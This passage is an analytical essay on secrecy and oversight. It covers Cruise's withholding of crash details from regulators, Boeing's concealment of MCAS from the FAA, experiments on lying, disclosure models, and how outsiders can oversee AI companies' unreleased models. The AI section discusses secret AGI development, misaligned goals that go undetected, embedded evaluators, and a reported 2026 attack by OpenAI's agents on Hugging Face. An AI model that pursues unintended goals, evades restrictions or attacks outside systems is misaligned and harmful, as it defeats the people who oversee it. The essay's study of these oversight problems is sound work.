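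An employee wrote that morning that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Two days later, Forbes asked whether the taxi had dragged the woman, as a city politician had said. Cruise chose not to answer and decided to stop showing reporters any video. The line about a complete stop stayed in the company's prepared material until 13 October, when a lawyer said he didn't think Cruise could say it.

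Cruise thought it owed regulators more than it owed the press. Its staff planned to show regulators the full 45-second video, which included the dragging, and then answer their questions. Before a briefing for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". During the briefing, the engineer's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two people also remembered that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards, one of its lawyers wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the taxi started moving again, so Cruise had reason to know what the officials had missed.

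Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later. About an hour after that, it filed a written crash report that left out the dragging, although the instructions called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A second report, due within ten days, left it out too. Cruise did not mention the dragging until its third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to do so and Cruise's chief legal officer had told staff to be complete.

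California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a similar briefing on 3 October. Its officials later said the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered playing the full version, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer couldn't settle the matter. An employee who had not attended told the investigators that a colleague had come out relieved, saying "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, partly because of what the company had failed to disclose.

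Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Some facts support this conclusion. Cruise gave one regulator the full video within hours, which it would have been unlikely to do if it meant to hide the dragging from another. That same afternoon it played the video without trouble to the city's police, fire and transport officials, and answered their questions about the dragging.

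But the firm did not interview any regulators, and it was working for Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. That admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

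Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different acts. Quinn Emanuel's best evidence of good faith concerns the briefings and the video, while the criminal charge concerned the written report. The paralegal who drafted that report said he hadn't known about the dragging, but Cruise's rules required approval from the same deputy general counsel who had called the dragging the biggest issue that morning. The admission doesn't prove anyone's state of mind, since a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't identify who had the intent. The evidence about the press is clearer, because senior communications staff knew that the line about a complete stop was false while their team was still giving it out.

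The written report also shows how an omission can amount to a false statement. When a form requires post-crash details, there is almost an agreement that anything left out didn't happen, so an official who finds no mention of a second movement will conclude that there wasn't one.

The California Public Utilities Commission also fined Cruise $112,500, the most it could. Carrier Management (2024) breaks this down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company withheld information. The commission had also accused Cruise of misleading the public about their dealings, after the company claimed in a blog post to have shared information proactively. Cruise's internal messages support its claim that an employee offered the commission the video on 3 October, but the analyst he spoke to swore that the employee had made no such offer.

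NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, two of them about this accident. In NHTSA's consent order, Cruise says it checked all its earlier reports and amended four that lacked details about the automated system's part in a crash. So the omissions on 3 October may partly have reflected how Cruise usually filled in the form.

The three fines total about $2.1 million, but losing its permit hurt Cruise more. In December 2023 the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its executives had worried more about headlines than about fines, and leaving out facts led to worse headlines. Luu, who published detailed notes on the investigation, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. He offers no comparison to prove this, and one would be hard to make because technology companies seldom publish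 investigations this detailed.

### How readily people lie

Experiments suggest that most people would rather not lie, even for money. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money based on that report. The researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with the results expected by chance.

In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes made little difference, at least up to about $50. The researchers then ran experiments to find out why, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

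Wanting to look honest can affect the size of a lie. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (2018), Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel had participants draw a number from one to ten and paid them according to the number they reported. Some drew in private, and others drew on a computer, where the experimenters could later check the number. Liars most often claimed a ten, but more of them told a smaller lie when nobody could check. A modest claim is more believable than a ten when the draw is private, but on the computer a small lie is as easy to detect as a big one. By analogy, an organisation whose claims outsiders can't check might prefer an account that is mostly true but leaves out the worst part.

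People lie much more when a partner profits too. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) put people in pairs. The first person rolled a die in private and reported the number to the second, who then rolled and reported. Both earned money only if the reports matched, and higher matching numbers paid more. Honest pairs would match one time in six. These pairs reported a match about four times in five, roughly 1.5 times as often as people who rolled and reported both numbers alone. Both players had a reason to lie, because the first could raise the value of a match and the second could create one.

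A team that shares a secret resembles these pairs in that each member gains from the others' false reports. The comparison is limited because the games involve small sums and harm only the experimenter's budget. Participants also hadn't been keeping a secret beforehand, so the experiments can't show whether secrecy makes a later lie more likely. And participants had to report a number, while a Cruise employee could show a video and wait for questions, which someone who dislikes lying may find much easier than saying something false. Low rates of lying in the laboratory therefore don't rule out a great deal of deception by omission at work.

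### Refusing every time

If refusing to answer would give a secret away, one remedy is to refuse even when there is no secret. In the 1970s a journalist asked the CIA for records of its attempts to keep the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and American lawyers still call this kind of reply a Glomar response.

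Suppose a reporter asks a laboratory two years in a row whether it works on a certain virus. The laboratory doesn't work on it in the first year but does in the second. If it answers "no" and then "no comment", she can work out what has changed. If it says both times that it never discusses which viruses it studies, she learns nothing, and the laboratory hasn't lied.

Refusing to answer can give a lot away if some laboratories with nothing to hide do answer. Suppose 20 of 100 laboratories work on a particular virus. If all 100 refuse to say whether they do, the chance that a laboratory that refuses is doing the work stays at one in five. If the 20 still refuse but only a quarter of the other 80 do, 40 laboratories refuse and half of them are hiding the work, so the chance rises to one in two.

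The policy of uniform refusal is hard to keep up because a laboratory with nothing to hide can't say "no" when that would be true and useful, even if a false rumour is costing it money. In the disclosure models, sellers with good test results had the same incentive to speak up. The policy also keeps the secret shallow at best, because people learn from the refusal that there are things the laboratory won't discuss.

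Cruise could not have protected itself this way once it had started showing reporters a video that cleared it of causing the first collision, because its later refusal to show any more was informative. A consistent rule would have meant withholding crash videos even when they helped the company. On the night of the accident, its head of government affairs complained that being "so afraid of releasing an exonerating video" felt like fighting with both arms tied. A uniform refusal suits questions that nobody has a duty to answer, but it does not work with a regulator that has the legal power to demand an answer.

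### Whether hiding a belief is lying

Some people think that staying silent can itself be lying. Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused much of the AI safety community of lying about what it believed. In their account, many of its members thought that in a saner world all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) would already have stopped. They say these people kept quiet in public because they feared losing influence, and endorsed milder measures such as responsible scaling policies, under which a company ties further development of its models to safety conditions. Leahy and Alfour hold that hiding a belief is lying if it "predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the speaker's intentions. They say this concealment did damage, because politicians and others then told them that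 most AI safety experts disagreed with them.

Readers objected to the definition. Daniel Filan pointed out that if he doesn't mention that he takes an iron supplement once a week, people will predictably assume he doesn't, and nobody would call that a lie. On another forum, a commenter compared the advocates with someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. She isn't being dishonest unless she misrepresents what she would prefer. These examples show that the definition is too broad, but they don't show that everyone it was aimed at was honest, since a listener is more likely to care about an adviser's view of human extinction than about whether someone takes iron.

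Others disputed the facts. Paul Christiano, whose work on responsible scaling policies the essay had singled out, replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt called the essay misleading and doubted that the people it criticised held the belief it attributed to them. He said many of them thought policies short of a pause could bring the risk of extinction below 10%. If he's right, they weren't hiding the belief. Greenblatt still agreed that people and organisations, especially AI companies, should state their views on the risk clearly.

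Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected to the accusation of bad faith, arguing that people can't reason together once one treats the other's words as calculated moves. He also asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection with Control AI, an initially anonymous campaign against responsible scaling policies. By then, the campaign's website listed a director who also worked at Conjecture, the AI company Leahy ran. Filan replied that people can have good reasons to speak anonymously, such as avoiding unfair retaliation.

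Eli Tyre agreed with nearly everything in the essay except its framing. He described people in AI policy who argue for regulation by saying that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They believe this, but leave out their fear that AI itself might take over, because it sounds too strange. Tyre thinks this omission becomes a lie if someone asks them directly about a takeover and their answer implies a lower risk than they believe.

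Another commenter, habryka, tested this standard on a Senate hearing. A senator had asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, said he didn't know and that it was a difficult question. Tyre was unsure whether to call that a lie. Ben Pace thought Matheny had avoided the question, which Pace considered hiding rather than lying. Arthur Conmy first thought Matheny was answering a question about timing, then agreed that he seemed to be deliberately avoiding the subject of risk. None of them had established what Matheny privately believed, and nobody can show that he lied without knowing what he believed.

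How much a listener can infer from silence depends on what the speaker has committed to telling them. Cruise left out facts that its crash form required, while an advocate writing an article does not promise to include everything they believe. A witness before a Senate committee falls somewhere between the two, because the senators have asked him a question and will reasonably treat his reply as the best he can give.

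Leahy and Alfour invited anyone who disagreed to prove them wrong by stating their beliefs in public. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in reply that if he had a magic button that would stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence for 50 years, he would press it. He still didn't think people should call for a pause, because he doubted that a generic one imposed by governments would be good policy.

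## What can outside overseers do when work is secret?

California's motor vehicle department could suspend Cruise's permit because its officials knew about the crash, eventually found out what the taxi did afterward, understood why that mattered, and had the legal power to act. Any overseer needs the same four things: knowledge that the work exists, true information about it, the skill to judge that information, and the power to act. Without one of these, the others can be useless. For example, an agency with excellent engineers can't inspect a laboratory it has never heard of, and a newspaper can't close a dangerous plant, however much its reporters know about it.

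Which of the four an overseer loses depends on what the team hides.

| What the team hides | What the overseer loses |
|---|---|
| That the project exists | Any reason to look, which makes skill and legal power useless |
| Its risks | True information, though the overseer can still ask questions or demand documents |
| Its technical content | Some of the skill to judge, because outside experts can't test a system they can't examine |
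| How it makes decisions | Some of the power to act, because the overseer may learn of a decision too late or not know who could reverse it |

Alameda's officials didn't know about the experiment, so a public register of experiments would have helped them. It wouldn't have helped Cruise's regulators, who knew about the crash but lacked accurate information about it.

Compartmentalisation causes a further difficulty, because an inspector can question an honest employee and still learn little.

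### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately gave a reason to think that overseers might get true information without demanding it. Their argument, called unravelling, is that anyone with good news will publish it, so others can treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five laboratories have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can prove its score or stay silent, but none can fake a score. If all five stay silent, the public rates each at the average, 3. The laboratories that scored 4 and 5 do better by publishing. The public then knows that the silent ones scored 1, 2 or 3 and rates each at 2, so the laboratory with a 3 publishes as well. The rating for the two still silent falls to 1.5, so the laboratory with a 2 publishes. Only the laboratory with a 1 stays silent, and the public can infer its score.

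This works only if publishing has no downside. Suppose protests take 1.25 points from any laboratory that publishes. The laboratories that scored 4 and 5 still publish, but the one that scored 3 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 1.75 and silence gives it 2. The public can no longer tell a middling laboratory from the worst one. Punishing teams for publishing therefore makes silence less informative, because teams with nothing terrible to hide also stay silent.

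The public must also know that the laboratory has a score, which the disclosure models of Matthews and Postlewaite and of Polinsky and Shavell don't assume. If the laboratory itself is a deep secret, nobody notices its silence.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion when all these conditions hold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed what it was. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of senders who revealed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. How much senders withheld closely tracked how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were correct on average.

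In the laboratory example, suppose the public rates a silent laboratory 2.5, which is too high. The laboratories that scored 1 and 2 both stay silent, and the public overrates them by one point on average.

Feedback is easier to get in some fields than in others. A health inspector who visits the same restaurants every year can learn what a missing temperature log usually means, but someone deciding whether to worry about a new kind of AI model may have no earlier cases to learn from. A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. A regulator could do this by publishing the names of laboratories that declined its requests for test results.

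### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's dealings with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) show that an agency can have three of the four things it needs and still make a bad decision. Before an American airline could fly a new aircraft, the FAA had to decide whether the design was airworthy and how much extra training pilots needed. Groups with different managers made these decisions, and the Aircraft Evaluation Group made the one about training.

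The training group compared a new aircraft with the previous version and set a training level from A, the least demanding, to E. At Level B, a pilot could train in a few hours on a tablet. Level D generally required a full-flight simulator, so airlines paid for the simulators and lost the pilots' flying time. Boeing wanted no more than Level B for the 737 MAX, because airlines that already flew the older 737 would then save money by choosing the MAX over a competitor's aircraft.

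The MAX's larger engines made its nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn that pilots perform in certification tests but not on passenger flights. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in that test manoeuvre.

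Boeing later extended the system's range from roughly Mach 0.6–0.8 down to Mach 0.2, which covered nearly all the aircraft's flying speeds, including those around take-off and landing. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 records that Boeing told the FAA staff assessing airworthiness about the change but did not tell the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B.

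Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, whose team was responsible for informing the training group, found out about the change on 15 November 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. That was fair at the time, but a week later the chief pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the training group's draft report, saying it operated outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017. The group agreed, and its final report in July 2017 required only Level B training and, like the pilots' manuals, didn't mention MCAS.

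As at Cruise, an honest mistake became a deception when people learned the truth and kept using the old account. The chief pilot's motive is unusually well documented. Five days before the simulator session, he wrote, in a discussion of a different change to the flight controls, that telling the regulators about a difference would be "a huge threat" to the Level B decision. Two years earlier, he had predicted that colleagues would blame him personally if Boeing lost it. So he feared both an expensive requirement from the regulator and blame from inside his own company.

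The FAA's training group knew about the aircraft, had the skill to judge it and could require more training, but it lacked one fact that others at the agency already had. Boeing's concealment succeeded partly because of this structural secrecy at the FAA. A rule that sent notice of every flight-control change to both groups would have defeated the concealment, whatever Boeing's pilots said.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after this crash. The chief pilot had left Boeing by then, and his successor, the colleague from the 2016 chat, told the group that he hadn't known either. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, and the United States grounded the MAX three days later.

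In the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted conspiring to defraud the training group, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to a total of $2.51 billion. About $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, which could include payments Boeing had already made, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, equal to Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. In Becker's model, a fine equal to the gain deters only an offender who is certain to be caught. The compensation brought the total to about ten times the fine, but airlines could have sought much of that money through civil claims.

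Prosecutors decided that Boeing didn't need an independent monitor. Their reasons included that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior management had not facilitated it, and that other employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the expanded system. Boeing's agreement with prosecutors gives some reason to doubt that the problem was confined to two pilots, since one of the company's stated aims for the design was to avoid pilot training beyond Level B, though pressure to meet that aim isn't an instruction to deceive. Boeing negotiated the agreement to avoid a trial, and a Texas jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022, so the company's admissions shouldn't be read as proof of his guilt.

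In January 2024, two days before the three years ran out, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. In a later agreement with the company, the department said this was because Boeing had failed to build and enforce a compliance programme able to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 prosecutors asked to drop the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit the company, and O'Connor allowed it in November. On 31 March 2026 an appeals court refused the families' request to revive the case, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

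The criminal case therefore ended without a conviction. Boeing agreed to another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that O'Connor said he had no authority to refuse the deal, although he thought it failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. A lawyer for Boeing told the appeals court that more than 60 families had supported the deal.

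Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third jury trial over damages from the Ethiopian crash. In a separate case, an appeals court ruled that a lower court had wrongly let investors who accuse Boeing of concealing safety problems sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

Paul Cassell, who represents some of the families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, better pilot training would have prevented both crashes. O'Connor accepted that the deception had directly harmed the people who died. But the argument has a gap because the training group set requirements for American airlines, and neither aircraft belonged to one. Boeing also sent its other customers manuals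 that left out MCAS, so manuals that described it might have reached the Indonesian and Ethiopian crews even if a simulator requirement hadn't.

### Does being visible make organisations behave better?

Two studies of ordinary regulation suggest that publicity can improve conduct considerably. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000. Employers fined slightly above and slightly below the cutoff are probably similar apart from the press release. In his 2020 study *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson therefore compared what happened at other workplaces after penalties on either side of it.

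After a press release, other employers complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The fall in injuries suggests that employers did more than fix what inspectors would see, although they have some control over which injuries they report.

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead's *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008) examines a 1996 change to American law that made drinking water suppliers report to their customers every year on water quality and any violations. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could publicise it less directly. Bennear and Olmstead followed 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that the mailing requirement cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more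 serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

In both cases, publicity worked because it was a penalty. Employers don't want workers and neighbours to read that the workplace is dangerous, and a water company doesn't want to mail its customers a list of its failures. The avoidance model implies that such a penalty should also make hiding more attractive, but hiding was difficult in both cases. An employer can't easily hide an unguarded machine from an inspector on site, and water suppliers had to test their water even if the results were embarrassing. When hiding is difficult, fixing the problem is often the easiest way to avoid bad publicity.

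The Alameda researchers and the Boeing pilots had more control over what their overseers learned. Publicity might have made them more careful, or more secretive. Neither study shows which, because both covered industries where the government already knew whom to inspect and what to test for. The studies are good evidence for adding publicity to inspections, but much weaker evidence that threatening secretive teams with publicity will improve their behaviour.

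### The argument against building powerful AI in secret

AI companies can use a new model internally for months before outsiders know what it can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, objects to this in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence strictly, as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, and thinks companies may well build it before 2030.

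Kokotajlo guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects them to wait longer as their systems become more powerful, because they will fear public anger, faster rivals and being shut down. Secrecy should also get easier, since fewer people need to know about the research when AI does much of it.

Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. Kokotajlo expects the company to involve the White House partly to protect itself, since a president who already supports the project is more likely to see an employee who goes public as a traitor than as a whistleblower.

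He thinks the most likely result is a system that has goals its makers didn't intend but that the small circle wrongly believes is safe. If the circle is right that the system is safe, its members will have extraordinary power over everyone else, and may be tempted to use that power to avoid being held responsible for risks they took earlier.

Many of these steps are guesses, and Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in them. Companies also have reasons to be open, since they need customers and investors, and secrets are hard to keep when employees talk and data centres are enormous. He concedes that secrecy would be difficult if a system had to learn from millions of customers. His point about the small circle is stronger because it doesn't require the project to be completely hidden. Outsiders may know that a company has a powerful new model and still have no way to check the model's safety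 or challenge the company's decisions.

His main historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would stop funding it, but Soviet spies still learned a great deal, so the secrecy limited oversight without keeping out a rival. The comparison is somewhat selective. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944 to keep the money coming. The project also began as a race against Germany, and the secrecy seems to have worked there, since Germany's leading nuclear physicists were astonished by the news of Hiroshima.

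Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing progress would intensify the race, and that someone who cut corners on safety would win it. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He also says he used to treat openness as all or nothing. He would still keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) secret so that terrorists couldn't run it. But he would have companies publish the best scores their internal models achieve, explain publicly why they believe those models are safe, let employees criticise that explanation without permission, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use.

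One objection to disclosure is that it would help competitors. Kokotajlo's reply about Chinese spying doesn't fully answer it, because American companies probably don't spy on one another as effectively as a foreign intelligence service does. They could learn a lot from a rival's disclosures, including which research directions work. Evidence of a breakthrough could also help them raise money. If the leading company has to worry about a closer rival, it may spend less time on safety. A rule that applied to every company would be fairer but could still speed up the field.

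How much disclosure would speed up rivals depends on what companies disclose. A test score shows that something is possible but not how to do it, though knowing it is possible can persuade a rival to try. A safety explanation mostly describes evidence about risk, much of which would be of little use in building a stronger model. Access to the model itself reveals more, because a competitor could train its own system on the answers. Kokotajlo's proposal to let employees talk freely may be the hardest to limit, since a critic may need to describe how a system works to explain why it is dangerous. The risk of speeding up rivals is therefore a better reason to restrict some of his measures than to reject all of them.

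### How much do more reviewers help?

Kokotajlo expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking a company's safety claims. How much that helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

Suppose a system has a serious flaw, and each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding it. The probability that all three members of a small team miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 66%. With nine reviewers, that chance rises to about 96%.

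Reviewers who trained together, use the same tests or rely on the same company documents tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all serious flaws are invisible to the standard tests, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any of the others. Each reviewer then finds 30% of all serious flaws. Three together find only 47%, and nine find just under the 50% limit. Adding one reviewer with a different method, who has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that the standard tests miss, would raise the total from about 50% to 65%.

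More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each has an independent 5% chance of reporting a problem that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three reviewers and 37% with nine. Someone has to judge which reports are right, and in Kokotajlo's scenario the same small circle still does that. A wider group of critics would make it harder for the circle to dismiss a serious warning quietly, but the circle would still make the decision.

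### What outsiders can see of unreleased models

By October 2026, outsiders mostly knew that powerful unreleased models existed, because companies described some of what their models could do. That month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. Mathematicians can check the proofs without access to the model, but the proofs don't show whether the model follows instructions or tries to get around restrictions. In September, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, and acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure. Outsiders can't easily repeat either company's measurements, and they don't know what the companies left out.

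Some governments see more of this work than the public does. OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary testing agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using models internally. The state's records law gives the public no right to see these summaries. Because the summaries cover the companies' own assessments, the state depends on the companies to have looked for the right dangers, much as the FAA's training group depended on Boeing's pilots.

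Companies also decide when some outside reviews take place. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's safety policy requires a full external review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, but Anthropic judges whether a report meets those conditions. Outside investigators examined OpenAI's systems after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

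Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee, could inspect its work before anything went wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies accept such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match this voluntary commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

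Whether the pledges improve oversight will depend largely on their terms. A company would find it hard to hide work from an evaluator who can see every internal model, including projects that most employees don't know about, but an evaluator who sees only the models the company selects could miss the most important one. If the company can veto what evaluators publish, the public will again be unable to tell whether silence means they found nothing or weren't allowed to report it. A company that chooses and pays its evaluators could also replace those who cause trouble.

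An embedded evaluator might discover that a model is dangerous on the first day the company uses it internally, and still have no authority to stop that use. On 29 September, six technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The evaluator would therefore have to persuade the company's leaders to stop, or find an outside authority willing and able to make them.

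## What does secrecy do to the beliefs people hold in common?

An embedded evaluator who wants a company's leaders to stop using a dangerous model has a better chance if the staff back her. Many employees would join an objection but not start one, so whether they back her depends a lot on what each thinks the others believe.

Suppose a company wants two engineers, Ana and Ben, to sign off on a launch that each privately considers unsafe. If both refuse, the company delays the launch, and each of them values the delay at 10. If only one refuses, the launch goes ahead and that engineer loses 20. An engineer who signs gains and loses nothing. If Ana thinks Ben will refuse with probability p, her expected payoff from refusing is 10p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two-thirds.

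Ben emails Ana that he'll refuse to sign if he hears that she will too. She writes back to agree, but the company's mail filter blocks a lot of messages, and she thinks there is only a 60% chance that he got hers. If he didn't, he'll sign. So she signs as well, and the launch goes ahead against the wishes of both. If they had talked in the same room, each would have seen the other listening, and both could have refused.

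Economists and philosophers say that a group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A group's shared social reality is what its members believe and know the others believe too, which lets them act on it together. Ana and Ben had the same belief but couldn't act on it. Secrecy puts more people in their position by confining doubts to private conversations.

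### Private doubts and public agreement

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something and each wrongly thinks the others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented an example at Princeton University in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). They asked students how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of the student body as a whole. Over a semester, men's attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly took to be the norm, but women's did not. Students who felt out of step were more alienated from the university.

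Some of the gap may come from students wanting to look responsible to a researcher, though that wouldn't explain why the men's attitudes moved. Pluralistic ignorance doesn't require secrecy. Nobody had told these students to keep quiet, but they could see one another drinking and couldn't see one another's doubts. Secrecy makes pluralistic ignorance harder to correct, because a rule against discussing a project, or against using alarming words in writing, as at General Motors, also hides how worried people are.

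The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. An engineer falsifies her preference if she tells a meeting that she supports a launch date she thinks is reckless. She also makes it harder for the next speaker to object, because that speaker now counts her among the supporters.

Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) applies the idea to the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which looked stable until 1989 and then fell within months. Many citizens had disliked these governments for years while supporting them in public. As protests grew, people learned how many others agreed with them, and each new protester made it safer for the next to join.

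He also argued that people who hide a view hide their reasons for it. Those reasons then disappear from public discussion, and newcomers who never hear them may sincerely believe what older members only pretended to believe. On a technical team, a new engineer could become confident in a design because her colleagues act confident, even though several of them have doubts.

### How one confidential objection can silence six people

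The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of chain reaction in 1978. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose seven employees all think a project is unsafe. One will object even if nobody else has, another will object once one colleague has, and so on up to the last, who waits for six. If everyone can see the objections, the first employee's objection prompts the second's, and so on until all seven have objected.

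Suppose a manager keeps the first objection confidential. The other six employees still see no objections, so none of them speaks. The manager has heard one complaint and may conclude that the other six are content. If the manager instead hides only the fourth objection, four people object and three stay silent.

In Granovetter's example, each person in a crowd of 100 joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of one is replaced by someone with a threshold of two, only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer can't tell what people want by watching what they do. For the same reason, a quiet laboratory is weak evidence that its staff are satisfied.

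With these seven thresholds, keeping the objection confidential has the largest possible effect. It would have no effect if everyone would speak regardless, or if each employee needed three others to go first, because then nobody would speak even in the open. The model also leaves out a benefit of confidentiality, which is that the first employee may be willing to object only in private. The manager could then publish the number of objections without the names, although with only seven employees, people might guess who had objected.

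A long list of objectors doesn't prove that they are right. If six employees have objected to a project, a seventh might join them because their objections make speaking safer, or because she takes them as evidence that the project is dangerous. But if five of the six took their lead from the first, she is relying on one person's judgment.

### Insiders and outsiders

In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906), the German sociologist Georg Simmel described how secrets divide people. People who hold a secret feel special because others are excluded from it, whatever the secret is. Outsiders tend to assume that anything hidden must be important, and often that it is dangerous. Members of a secret society depend on one another's silence, which binds them together and separates them from everyone else. Simmel drew on historical examples such as the Freemasons and did not measure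 any of these effects.

*Secrecy at Work*, by Jana Costas and Christopher Grey, applies Simmel's ideas to ordinary workplaces. It treats secrecy as a social process as well as a store of hidden information. The process includes formal measures, such as passwords and non-disclosure agreements, and informal habits, such as sharing gossip in confidence. People learn from both who belongs. For example, an engineer who notices that conversation stops when she sits down at lunch learns that she is an outsider, even if she never finds out what the others were discussing. The book mainly offers a theory of how secrecy works, so it doesn't establish how often such divisions do harm.

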